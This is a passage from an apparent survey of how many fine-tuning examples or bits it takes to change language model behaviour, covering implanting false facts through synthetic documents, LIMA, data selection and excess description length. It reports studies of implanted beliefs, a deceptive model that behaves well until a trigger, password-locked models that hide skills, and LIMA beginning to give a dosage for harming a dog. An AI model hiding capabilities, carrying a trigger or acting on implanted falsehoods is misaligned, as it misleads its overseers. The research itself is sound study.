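A stricter probe, trained to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements, caught most of the false facts. It missed all the false versions of events after the end of the training data and three of the five false versions of earlier events. The synthetic documents use more words expressing surprise than ordinary text, and the probe may have responded to that, so detection does not necessarily mean that the model disbelieves a fact. The real later events were often surprising, so the original model already leaned toward many of the false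 versions, which makes the success with those events less impressive.

### Would more documents make an implausible fact stick?

Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000, and models typically began to favor the false fact between 2,000 and 10,000. At 10,000, models already scored well on direct questions about the subtle errors and the false events from before the cutoff. With more documents, results kept improving for the egregious facts, as did scores on a harder test in which the model compared detailed accounts of the true and false worlds. So implausible facts need more documents, at least to reach a given score on direct questions.

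Repeating documents worked less well than writing new ones, but only for the implausible facts. With the number of training steps held constant, the model learned the plausible facts about as well from far fewer documents, each repeated more often. But for one egregious fact, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 lowered the score on direct questions from 80 to 50 percent. This fits the earlier distinction between evidence and adjustment. More steps may be enough to shift a weak preference, but a strong one requires more varied evidence against it.

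It is still unknown whether enough documents would make an egregious fact as robust as a plausible one. At 40,000 documents, egregious facts were still fragile under criticism, but their scores on direct questions were still rising, and Slocum and colleagues did not report a point at which the difference disappeared. The variety of documents probably matters too. When Slocum and colleagues used more kinds of document but kept the total at 40,000, answers to direct questions hardly changed, but the models became much better at applying the fact elsewhere. O'Neill and colleagues, using only 24 examples, found the same difference between reciting a fact and using it.

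As with the medical terms, a measurement taken before training predicted much of what training would achieve. Slocum and colleagues measured how much log-probability the original model assigned to the false answers on multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this explained nearly 60 percent of the variation between facts. Asking the model to rate each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted the results less well.

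Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that the depth of a belief can differ even when the fact and the amount of training are similar. They chose 12 recent events for which Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true outcome, and made two training sets for the false version of each event. For one set, they instructed the model generating the answers to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. For the other, they gave it a coherent story about a world in which that outcome was true. They removed the instructions and stories before training.

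All the models trained on the first kind of data asserted the false outcome when they answered new questions, but a probe showed that many still represented the true outcome as more credible. Models trained on the coherent story usually represented the false outcome as more credible. A learning curve based on the models' answers would have shown both kinds of training succeeding. Yet models that kept more of the true belief also gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

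The change can also be quite specific to the trained fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B models, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. They then used a tool that estimates which words a model's internal state points toward, and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect". These words appeared when a model dealt with other false facts, but not with the one it had been trained on. However, the training also made the models worse at telling real people and places from invented ones.

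Sutradhar and Roger also taught a model a general rule: treat any statement inside a special tag in the prompt as true. Unlike an isolated fact, this rule can be tested on statements the model never saw in training. On simple questions, the share of answers that followed the tagged statement without mentioning its source was 9 percent before training, 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000. Most of the improvement came from the first 100 facts, but each fact came with 200 to 500 documents, so those 100 facts required at least 20,000 documents. The resulting beliefs were also less robust to pressure than those from training on a single fact.

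### Consistent false rules

An egregious falsehood might be hard to teach a model because it is false or because it conflicts with what the model has already learned. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) separated these explanations by training models from random weights, so they had no earlier knowledge that could conflict with the falsehoods. Each of 5,000 mathematical problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some training sets, while in others one false rule produced the error in every problem of the same type.

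The score was the model's probability for the correct solution divided by its total probability for that solution and all the wrong ones the error generator could produce. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50 percent. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0 percent. With a consistent false rule, models of four sizes scored between 46.7 and 49.3 percent when the two solutions were equally long. Larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, also scored close to 50 percent with such a rule.

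In these tests, a consistent false rule did about as well as the true one. Krestnikov measured which solution the models preferred after training, not how fast they learned each one, so it is only a reasonable guess that they would learn both equally fast. If that guess is right, a pretrained model resists the inverse cube law because of everything else it has learned about gravity, and a model pretrained on consistent texts about an inverse cube world would resist the inverse square law instead.

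The one exception came when the false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct. In that case, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 55.6 percent of the probability. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. An earlier version of the paper argued that models prefer true answers because false systems take longer to describe, but better measurements did not support that claim. Frequency had a much clearer effect. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons, and at 80 percent they preferred it in 90 percent.

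## Aligning a model with a thousand examples

The best-known low count of training examples in this field is for behaving like a helpful assistant, a much broader target than a fact or a rule of grammar. A model fresh from pretraining only continues text, so it may follow a question with a list of similar questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through *post-training*. In the early 2020s this usually meant fine-tuning on very large sets of instructions and answers, often followed by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer.

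In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) left most of this out. They took LLaMa, a pretrained model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples with no reinforcement learning. They wanted varied requests, all answered in a uniform style. The question-and-answer site Stack Exchange supplied 400 examples, the how-to site wikiHow 200, a Reddit forum for short stories 150, and a collection of language tasks 50. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long, written in the first person or dependent on other answers.

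Zhou and colleagues trained the model for 15 epochs in batches of 32, then used 50 extra prompts to pick a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs. They could not rely on perplexity because it rose on held-out Stack Exchange answers even as the model's own answers improved. The version they picked had therefore trained on each of the 1,000 examples five to ten times, over roughly 160 to 310 gradient steps.

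### How people judged the result

The test had 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 written by a second group of the researchers. For each prompt, crowd workers saw one answer from LIMA and one from one of five other systems, and chose the better one, or neither if the difference was small. One of the five, Alpaca 65B, was the same LLaMa model that LIMA started from, fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The other four were commercial systems as they stood in April 2023, including DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

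| Compared with | LIMA better | Neither clearly better | Other system better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The Alpaca row is the most informative about training data because both models started from the same weights. It shows that 1,000 good examples can beat 52,000 worse ones. The other rows also reflect differences between the pretrained models.

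Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers on their own merits and found that 44 met the request and 25 were excellent. Most of these requests resembled a training example in format, so they put together 20 that did not. LIMA met 16 of those, and nine of its answers were excellent.

To find out what made the small dataset work, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMa on several alternatives and had ChatGPT grade the answers from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples scored half a point higher than training on 2,000 unfiltered ones. It also scored significantly higher than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. They attribute the difference from wikiHow to Stack Exchange's more diverse prompts, but note that the two sites differ in other ways. The score stayed level as the number of Stack Exchange examples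 grew up to 16-fold.

Because the score stayed level, we know the curve had already flattened, but not where it rose. The same behavior might have appeared after 100 examples, or 30. Two smaller experiments suggest that parts of it needed very few. In the first, LIMA's training examples were all single exchanges, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns across ten live conversations. When its training included 30 longer dialogues, it failed in 1 of 46, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45 to 76 percent. In the second, six examples of answers with a required structure, such as a product page with named parts, made the model much better at handling such requests. It could then write a marketing plan with the requested headings, although no training example contained a marketing plan.

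### From a low count to prior possession

Zhou and colleagues interpret these results with the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it which formats to use when it talks to users. If this is true, a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model. They found that it was, and concluded that this strongly supports the hypothesis.

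We can infer from the small number of examples that the model already had the knowledge it used in its answers. LIMA could explain how to cook shakshuka and write a comedy routine about a California power company, and 1,000 examples cannot have taught it about both along with everything else people asked. The inference is weaker for the behavior of answering like an assistant. A model could learn an assistant's tone quickly because it already represents such a character, or because the tone amounts to a few simple habits.

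In a small industry experiment reported in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to answer in a conversational tone. With 100 examples and suitable settings, over 90 percent of its answers passed the test for this tone after no more than about 20 gradient steps. The test required a score of at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, which depends only on the length of words and sentences, so a model could pass by learning only to use shorter words and sentences. The model needed fewer training examples when its original weights were stored as 8-bit integers than in a 16-bit format.

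LIMA's test measured much more than a readability formula does, so this explanation cannot account for all of LIMA's success. But it does mean that the figure of 1,000 examples combines several things: knowledge that must have come from pretraining, a tone that almost any language model may pick up easily, and judgment about which requests to refuse, which the test hardly examined.

### What preference votes leave out

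*MetaAI*, a forum post critical of the experiment, makes this last point its main objection. Developers use RLHF largely to stop a model from giving abusive, false or dangerous answers, and a count of preferred answers is a poor measure of that. A chatbot that gives slightly better answers than its rival but abuses the user one time in ten could win most of the comparisons and still be the worse product.

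The direct evidence on safety is thin. LIMA's training set had 13 examples of declining a harmful request in part or in full. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts (80 percent), including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, it recommended an antihistamine and began to give the dosage. The researchers supplied most of the test prompts themselves, and they did not test the other five systems on the 30 sensitive ones, so LIMA's safety rate can't be compared with theirs.

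The post's author also thinks the headline figures overstate LIMA's performance. Zhou and colleagues wrote that its answers were as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 percent of cases, but 25 of those 43 percentage points are ties. The author estimates that evaluators forced to choose would have picked LIMA 29 percent of the time against GPT-4 and 54 percent against DaVinci003. Some commenters were more favorable. One argued that human judgment is better than most benchmarks, and that GPT-4 was the hardest available comparison.

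Another commenter drew a more useful distinction, between a model that gives good answers 99.7 percent of the time and a model that has a 99.7 percent chance of never giving a dangerous one. LIMA's test was too small to establish even the first, because a model that failed on 0.3 percent of requests would have about a 41 percent chance of getting through 300 prompts without a failure. A thousand examples may be enough to make the typical answer good but far too few to make bad answers rare, which requires reaching a much higher threshold on the same curve.

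The post goes further and argues that no small set of good examples can make a model safe. A thousand helpful answers are equally consistent with a helpful character and with a deceptive one that behaves well until some trigger appears. The training data is ambiguous, as it was with RoBERTa and the word "the". LIMA didn't necessarily learn the deceptive character, which was presumably much less probable after pretraining, but nothing in the training set or the test could distinguish the two.

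### Style and reasoning on separate curves

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, replaced preference votes with tests that have right answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on math, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer, using from 100 to 10,000 examples where the data allowed. Accuracy kept rising as they added examples, roughly following a power law:

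P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each curve. Under such a law, every doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, which is about 1.15 if b is 5. The law must fail before accuracy reaches 100 percent. Within its range, there is no point at which the model has learned the task, so the sample complexity depends on the chosen threshold.

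Raghavendra and colleagues then looked at formatting separately from mathematical ability. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Each training answer splits the problem into smaller questions, answers them in turn, and puts the final number after a fixed marker. A model can learn this layout without getting better at math. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B before training and after 100, 1,000 and all 7,500 examples, and had GPT-4o check every wrong answer for formatting errors, reasoning errors and miscalculations. Formatting errors had largely disappeared by 100 examples, while reasoning errors and miscalculations kept falling up to the full set. The pattern was similar for the multi-step questions.

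The model was therefore learning at least two targets from the same examples, a layout and a way of solving problems, and it learned them at different speeds. A single curve for the whole dataset would blend the two. The dataset looks easier to learn when the test measures layout than when it measures correct answers. The same split appears in the next section, where researchers measure format learning in bits.

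Raghavendra and colleagues also report that total mistakes correlated more closely with reasoning errors (r² of 0.98 for math) than with formatting errors (0.93). With only four versions of the model, that difference means little, and the shapes of the curves are better evidence.

Their sharpest result is that a judge's preferences can hide a threefold difference in skill between two models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The LIMA version solved 14.7 percent of the test problems and the math version 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the wording from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA version on 84.4 percent of the problems and the math version on 0.24 percent, apparently because it rewarded a chatty style over a correct answer. On the multi-step questions, the judge agreed with the accuracy scores,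 so preference is not always misleading.

This evidence doesn't settle where the reasoning came from, because a rising curve could mean either that the model learned new reasoning from the extra examples or that it learned to apply reasoning it already had. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't acquire its capabilities entirely in pretraining, but they allow that the second explanation may be right.

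Raghavendra and colleagues also challenge the hypothesis on knowledge, using 100 news events from after the model's training data ended. They trained two copies of Llama 3 8B on the events, one of which had already trained on multi-step questions. That copy then answered 81 percent of direct questions about the events and 55 percent of questions that needed a further step, while the other answered 65 and 37 percent. They take this to show that reasoning practice helps a model absorb new facts. However, the practiced copy was already ahead before it saw the events, with 32 and 27 percent against 8 and 12. Training on the events improved both copies by about the same amount, 49 and 28 points for the practiced copy and 57 and 25 for the other. Practice made a clearer difference when the prompt included the event, doubling the improvement on questions that needed a further step from 22 to 44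 points.

### A thousand is not a constant

Je and Raffel tested 30 tasks in December 2025 and found that their learning curves differed widely, though most flattened by 2,500 to 5,000 examples. That variation is evidence against treating LIMA's figure as a rule for fine-tuning in general, as people sometimes do when they quote it.

Two benchmarks from September 2026 show how much learning speed can vary. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned to extract the points on which texts agree, conflict or stand alone, and got most of its improvement from the first 10 to 25 percent of the training data. In *PhysFieldBench* (2026), normalized accuracy on questions about images of physical fields rose from 4 percent after 900 examples to 46 percent after 2,250. An experimenter who stopped at LIMA's thousand would probably have concluded that the model could not learn the task. Doubling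 the data to 4,500 examples raised accuracy on the kinds of question in the training set from 53 to 58 percent but lowered it on other kinds from 26 to 16 percent.

Je and Raffel also tried to predict the shape of the curve without training. They used gradients, which give the direction in which each example would push the model's weights. They sampled 32 labeled examples from those the model was least confident about and measured how similar the directions of each pair of gradients were. When gradients point in similar directions, learning from one example helps with the rest. Across the 30 tasks, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.675 with the area under the learning curve and predicted it with an average error of 8.6 percent.

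The measure is closely related to the neural tangent kernel, which also compares examples by their effects on the weights. Unlike the eigenvalue ratio described earlier, the measure uses the labels, so it could in principle distinguish a real target from a shuffled one. Je and Raffel say they have no theory of why the least confident examples predict best.

### Which thousand?

Zhou and colleagues chose their 1,000 examples carefully, so their count may not apply to other examples. But the careful choice may have mattered less than they thought. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, took the 1,000 longest answers from Alpaca's 52,000. With GPT-4 as the judge, a Llama 2 7B model trained on these beat one trained on LIMA's examples in 46.3 percent of comparisons and lost in 28.3 percent.

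The two models' answers were about equally long, so any preference GPT-4 has for long answers would not explain this result. A second judge, Google's PaLM 2, also preferred the model trained on the longest answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long answers are hard to memorize, which pushes the model to learn the style instead. With the larger Llama 2 13B, the long answers did not clearly outperform LIMA's examples until Zhao and colleagues had another model rewrite the long answers.

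Selecting training examples has also had large effects in mathematics. For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of problems and kept 817. In a side experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on three sets of 500 problems, with solutions to all three from the same model. Replacing easy problems with hard ones raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American math competition, by 16 points to 51.5 percent. The hard problems came from earlier AIME papers, which gave that set an advantage on this test, but the model trained on them also did best on a broader collection of math problems. When they varied the solutions to one set of 500 problems, training on the best-written solutions gave AIME accuracy about 15 points higher than training on the worst.

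The pretrained model mattered even more. After training on the same 817 examples, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 57.1 percent on AIME, while Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design, scored 10.0 percent. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer model's pretraining data, which had more and better mathematics. A later section discusses how much of this performance is reasoning and how much is remembered answers, along with reinforcement learning on a single problem.

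Choosing examples generally helps much less than these cases suggest, at least with large sets. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) compared methods for picking 10,000 examples against five random draws of the same size, and most methods scored within the range of the random draws. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, found that methods that worked on one dataset or test often failed to beat random choice on another. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), many methods did worse than random choice when selecting large sets from large pools.

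The choice of examples matters more when the set is small. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, trained Llama 2 7B on 500 to 10,000 examples chosen to suit a particular test. Random choice often did worse than the selection methods on the smallest sets and caught up with many of them as the sets grew, but the best method changed with the pool of candidates. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) gives redundancy as the likely reason why choice matters more in small sets. A method that takes the highest-scoring examples may pick many near-copies, and in a small set each copy displaces a new example. A method that avoided near-copies did better with 0.5 percent of the pool, about 1,350 examples, than the older, highest-score method did with 1 percent.

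In that case, the choice of examples alone halved the number the model needed. A twofold difference between two targets is therefore weak evidence about naturalness if someone curated the examples for only one of them. Repeatedly drawing random examples for both targets gives a fairer comparison than using a carefully chosen thousand.

### Counting bits instead of examples

An example can be one word or a ten-page solution, and a developer can also change a model's behavior without any training, by writing a prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put all of these on one scale with *task complexity*. For a task T, a required score δ and a model with weights θ, it is

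C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T }

where P is a computer program and its length is in bits. The formula has the same form as the one for sample complexity, with programs in place of numbers of examples. In practice the programs are Python scripts together with any data they need. Standard software libraries are free, and so is the model itself.

They build short programs in three ways:

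| Method | What the program contains | Cost in bits, besides the script |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | Compressed examples, and code to train on them | −log₂ of the probability the model gives the examples |
| Adapter | The finished adapter weights | 16 per weight, or fewer at lower precision |
| Prompt | Compressed examples, sometimes with instructions | −log₂ of the probability the model gives the prompt |

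The first method works like Alice and Bob's scheme for sending labels. The program unpacks one batch at a time and trains the model on it. It must contain the questions as well as the answers, because it doesn't already have the inputs as Bob did.

Adapters take more bits by comparison. For a single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the smallest common type of adapter has 8,192 weights and takes 131,072 bits. Accordingly, prompts produced most of the best short programs, training on examples the best medium-sized ones, and adapters the best long ones. Counting fine-tuning examples covers only the middle of this range.

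Some of the programs were very short. On GSM8K, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent with almost no help, but OLMo3-32B reached 72.2 percent with a program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes. If this was one of the prompt-based programs, as its length suggests, the script took up 3,704 bits and the compressed prompt only 654. With a 3,992-bit program, the smaller OLMo3-7B improved from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard translation score.

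These lengths complicate the contrast between easy style and hard reasoning. The pretrained OLMo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on the math test GSM8K, and about 25 million on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys rules such as avoiding commas or using only lowercase letters. But IFEval has many different rules, while the layout in Raghavendra and colleagues' data was always the same, so "style" is probably too broad a category to have a single difficulty. A model can also pass part of IFEval by accident. Starting from random weights, OLMo3-7B could reach 26.6 percent on IFEval but only 1.1 percent on GSM8K, presumably because even meaningless text can follow a rule like avoiding commas.

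Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4 percent. After its developers post-trained it, the best score was 82.8 percent, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to the score. They describe this as a collapse in complexity, in which post-training shortens the program needed to reach the good performance that pretraining makes possible.

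Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the developers of both SmolLM3 and OLMo3 included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, which could partly explain the collapse. A model already trained on a test's own training problems needs little further training to do well on that test. The team added two other tasks to separate the effects, but the figures for math and instruction following may partly reflect this earlier training rather than a general gain in accessibility.

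### Upper bounds, and the reply to the critics

All of these figures are upper bounds. If a 4,358-bit program scores 72.2 percent, the complexity at that score is at most 4,358 bits, but a shorter program may exist. No general procedure can find the shortest one, because task complexity includes Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints a given string) as a special case, and no program can compute that for every string. This makes comparisons between targets risky. If the best known program is 4,000 bits for one target and a million for another, the second target may be harder, or researchers may have searched less thoroughly for a short program.

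Very short program lengths are also sensitive to the choice of programming language. Changing the language shifts every complexity by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a program of a billion bits. For a program of 4,358 bits, most of it probably ordinary Python code, the shift could be larger than the program's whole length. The length also leaves out the work of finding the program, so a thousand examples that took months to choose add no more to the length than a thousand equally predictable ones drawn at random.

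The definition does offer a way to separate a natural target from a short rule. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information that a model contains about a task as the task's complexity without the model minus its complexity with it. Ending every reply with "marigold" takes a very short program with or without the model, so the difference is close to zero. Solving word problems presumably takes an enormous program without a model and a short one with it. But nobody knows how to estimate the complexity of a task like GSM8K without a model, so the difference can't yet be measured for such tasks.

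In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many tasks that are complex on their own have short programs once a pretrained model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this version to answer Raghavendra and colleagues, who had taken the hypothesis to mean that performance should stop improving after a few examples. The new version specifies the required score, so a task can need only a short program for one score and a far longer one for a slightly higher score. OLMo3-32B reached 72.2 percent on GSM8K with 545 bytes and 78.4 percent with about 150 kilobytes, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. Given such a curve, one would expect performance to keep improving with more data, which is consistent with the first large gain needing only a short program.

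They reply similarly to a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, which counted knowledge as superficial only if retraining a model's output layer could bring it out, and found that math requires more than superficial knowledge. Retraining the output layer produced longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives did, so its failure is weak evidence that no short program exists.

The reply works, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for how short a program must be, or how high it must score, before an adaptation counts as superficial, because they see no principled way to choose one. Without a threshold, critics and defenders can accept all the same results and still disagree about whether an adaptation is superficial. The curve of score against program length is more informative than a verdict on the hypothesis.

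## Eliciting a skill and teaching one, measured in bits

A pretrained model can score zero on a multiplication test because it never learned to multiply, or because it can multiply but responds to each problem by writing another problem. Fine-tuning is called *elicitation* when it brings out a skill the model already has, and *teaching* when it builds a skill the model lacks. The score before training does not show which one a target requires.

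*The Elicitation Game* tests ways of recovering hidden skills, using models deliberately trained to reveal a skill only when the prompt contains a password. Prompting techniques recovered the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which changes a model's internal activations directly, did not. A low score may therefore result from how the model was tested rather than from a missing skill. This matters for safety because someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a dangerous skill that the model already has.

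Donoway, Joren and colleagues argue in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that accuracy, loss curves, codelength and sample complexity do not cleanly separate elicitation from teaching. Elicitation and teaching can start from the same score, and both improve it with more data. The number of examples also doesn't measure how much the model learns from each one. They therefore measure how many bits the model takes from its training data and can use on new examples.

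### Excess description length

*Excess description length* (EDL) is online codelength minus the bits that the final model would need for the same number of new labels:

EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − test loss of the final model)

Training for more epochs after the first can lower the final test loss, but it adds no terms to the sum, because Bob already has all the labels. An earlier measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the same type could reach, which researchers usually don't know.

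Here are two constructed runs, with losses in bits:

| Run | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Example 5 | Final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Slow | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.1 |

In the quick run, the five losses add up to 3.5 bits. The final model's total loss on five new labels would be 1.0 bit, so the model absorbed the other 2.5 bits during training. In the slow run, the five losses add up to 7.1 bits and the final model's total loss on five new labels would be 3.0, so the model absorbed 4.1. Both runs start with a loss of 2.0 bits, so the starting loss doesn't distinguish them. The model in the slow run absorbs more bits, but its final predictions are worse.

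EDL is easier to interpret after some rearranging. If the model makes one pass over the data, and its loss on each new example equals its test loss at that point, then

EDL = 1 × (drop in loss from example 1) + 2 × (drop from example 2) + 3 × (drop from example 3) + …

For the quick run, this is 1.2 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.5. A one-bit drop at the hundredth example counts a hundred times as much as one at the first. Dividing EDL by the total drop in loss gives the average position of the examples that produced the improvement, which is 1.4 in the quick run and 2.9 in the slow one. Under these conditions, the full loss curve contains all the information in EDL.

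The same assumptions allow us to calculate EDL as if training had stopped earlier:

| Examples used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick run, EDL per example | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Slow run, EDL per example | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Donoway and colleagues use these shapes to tell elicitation from teaching. In elicitation, EDL per example falls as the dataset grows, because most of the improvement comes from the first few examples. In teaching, it may rise at first, because the model has to learn several parts of the skill before any of them helps much on new questions.

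### Random labels, rival rules and missing concepts

Several simplified learners show what makes EDL large or small. If the labels are random yes-or-no answers, a model that gives both answers equal probability has an EDL of zero, because it needs 1 bit for each training label and would need 1 bit for each new one.

Memorizing the training labels does not raise EDL, because EDL subtracts the final model's loss on new questions, which memorization does not help with. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes a similar quantity, the *regret*, which instead subtracts the final model's loss on the training labels. If a model memorized 100 random labels perfectly, its regret would be about 100 bits, even though it had learned nothing that transfers.

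EDL can be negative if the model overfits. Suppose that 100 random labels take 1 bit each to encode in the first epoch, and that after later epochs the model assigns 90 percent probability to an arbitrary answer to every new question. It will be right half the time, and its average loss will be 1.74 bits, so EDL is 100 − 174 = −74 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative on average, but only if no training update is expected to worsen predictions on new data.

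A single training example may be enough to show which rule applies. The right response to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", depending on the task. Suppose a learner considers eight rules equally likely, and each gives a different answer to the first training question. The correct answer has a probability of 1/8, so encoding it takes 3 bits, and seeing it eliminates seven rules. If the remaining rule predicts every answer perfectly, EDL is 3 bits, however many questions the learner can now answer.

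Yes-or-no labels are less efficient. If four of the eight rules predict yes and four predict no, either label carries 1 bit and leaves four rules. A label that only one rule predicted would carry 3 bits and identify the rule, but such labels are rare, and a yes-or-no label cannot carry more than 1 bit on average. Donoway and colleagues suggest otherwise, but their proposition assumes that only one rule fits the example and that the rules divide evenly among the possible labels. Both can be true only when there are as many labels as rules. Their point about elicitation still holds, because a language model's answers are usually long enough to carry many bits. A model that already has the skill may also have few rules left to choose from.

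Other targets have many separate parts. In the simplified version, a task has 100 concepts, each example shows one of them at random, and seeing a concept once saves 1 bit on every later example of it. After 10 examples, the learner has seen at most a tenth of the concepts, and EDL per example is only 0.05 bits. EDL per example peaks at 0.30 bits after about 179 examples, when the learner has seen about 83 percent of the concepts. It falls to 0.10 bits after 1,000 examples because most new examples repeat old concepts.

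This is the rise and fall that Donoway and colleagues associate with teaching, but the peak comes at 179 examples whether each concept saves 1 bit or 10. A model that has partly learned every concept could therefore produce a curve with the same shape as a model that has learned none of them, only lower. The shape shows how the examples build on one another, and judging how much the model had left to learn also requires the height.

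EDL also gives little weight to rare situations, because it uses average test loss. A rule that saves 5 bits on 1 percent of questions lowers the average loss by only 0.05 bits. Fine-tuning could change a model's behavior in a rare but dangerous situation while hardly affecting the EDL.

### Format first, then skill

Raghavendra and colleagues found that formatting errors had largely disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving. A hypothetical example shows how this mix of fast and slow learning affects EDL. Suppose a model's answers start with 3 bits of avoidable loss from the wrong format and 3 bits from a missing skill. The format loss falls steadily to zero over the first 10 examples, and the skill loss over the first 1,000.

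| Training examples | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL per example, in bits | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

After 100 examples, the model has learned the format and a tenth of the skill. But EDL per example falls between 10 and 100 examples, so a researcher who tested only datasets of those sizes might wrongly conclude that the model already had the skill. Over all 1,000 examples, the format accounts for about 17 bits of EDL and the skill for about 1,500, although each lowers the final loss by 3 bits.

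These figures come from the definition of EDL. The paper's formula for the earliest stage gives values twice as large because it leaves out the fall in loss during the first pass. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of each response that contains the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

### Teaching the prerequisite first

The paper previews experiments from a companion paper, *Bits That Count*, which tested Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. As the amount of data increased, EDL per token fell steadily when training elicited a skill, but rose at first when training taught one. Shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero, so EDL was measuring something learnable and not just the effort of training.

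*Bits That Count* also covers reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. Often, a few bits from a single example brought out a large fraction of a model's best performance. Teaching a skill took orders of magnitude more information than eliciting one to reach comparable performance.

These comparisons would be circular if researchers used EDL to decide which tasks were elicitation. The most convincing experiment avoids this by changing what the model knows. The researchers first taught a model a prerequisite, such as multiplication written with operators, and then measured how much information it needed to learn the target task. Teaching the prerequisite reduced the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the curve changed from the teaching shape to the elicitation shape.

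The target was the same with and without the prerequisite, so a shorter rule cannot explain the difference. Prior training must have made the target easier to learn. Part of this effect could have come from the model learning how to format answers. Giving another model the same amount of training on an unrelated skill with the same format would test this.

The experiment shows that having a skill lowers EDL, but EDL can also be low when the model lacks the skill. One example is the habit of ending every reply with "marigold". If the model initially gives that word a probability of 1 in 100,000, encoding it takes about 17 bits in the first example and almost none after a few more. EDL is small, and EDL per example falls as the dataset grows, as in elicitation, even though the model didn't have the habit before training.

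*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) takes nearly the same area under the loss curve to be the description length of the final model, and calls a model simple if it takes few samples to learn. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL measures how much predictions improved, not how the model improved them. As with example counts, an arbitrary rule of similar length would be a useful control.

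### How few weights are enough?

The previewed experiments also compared adapters with full fine-tuning. Adapters did clearly worse once EDL exceeded about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight for elicitation, or about 1 bit per trainable weight for teaching.

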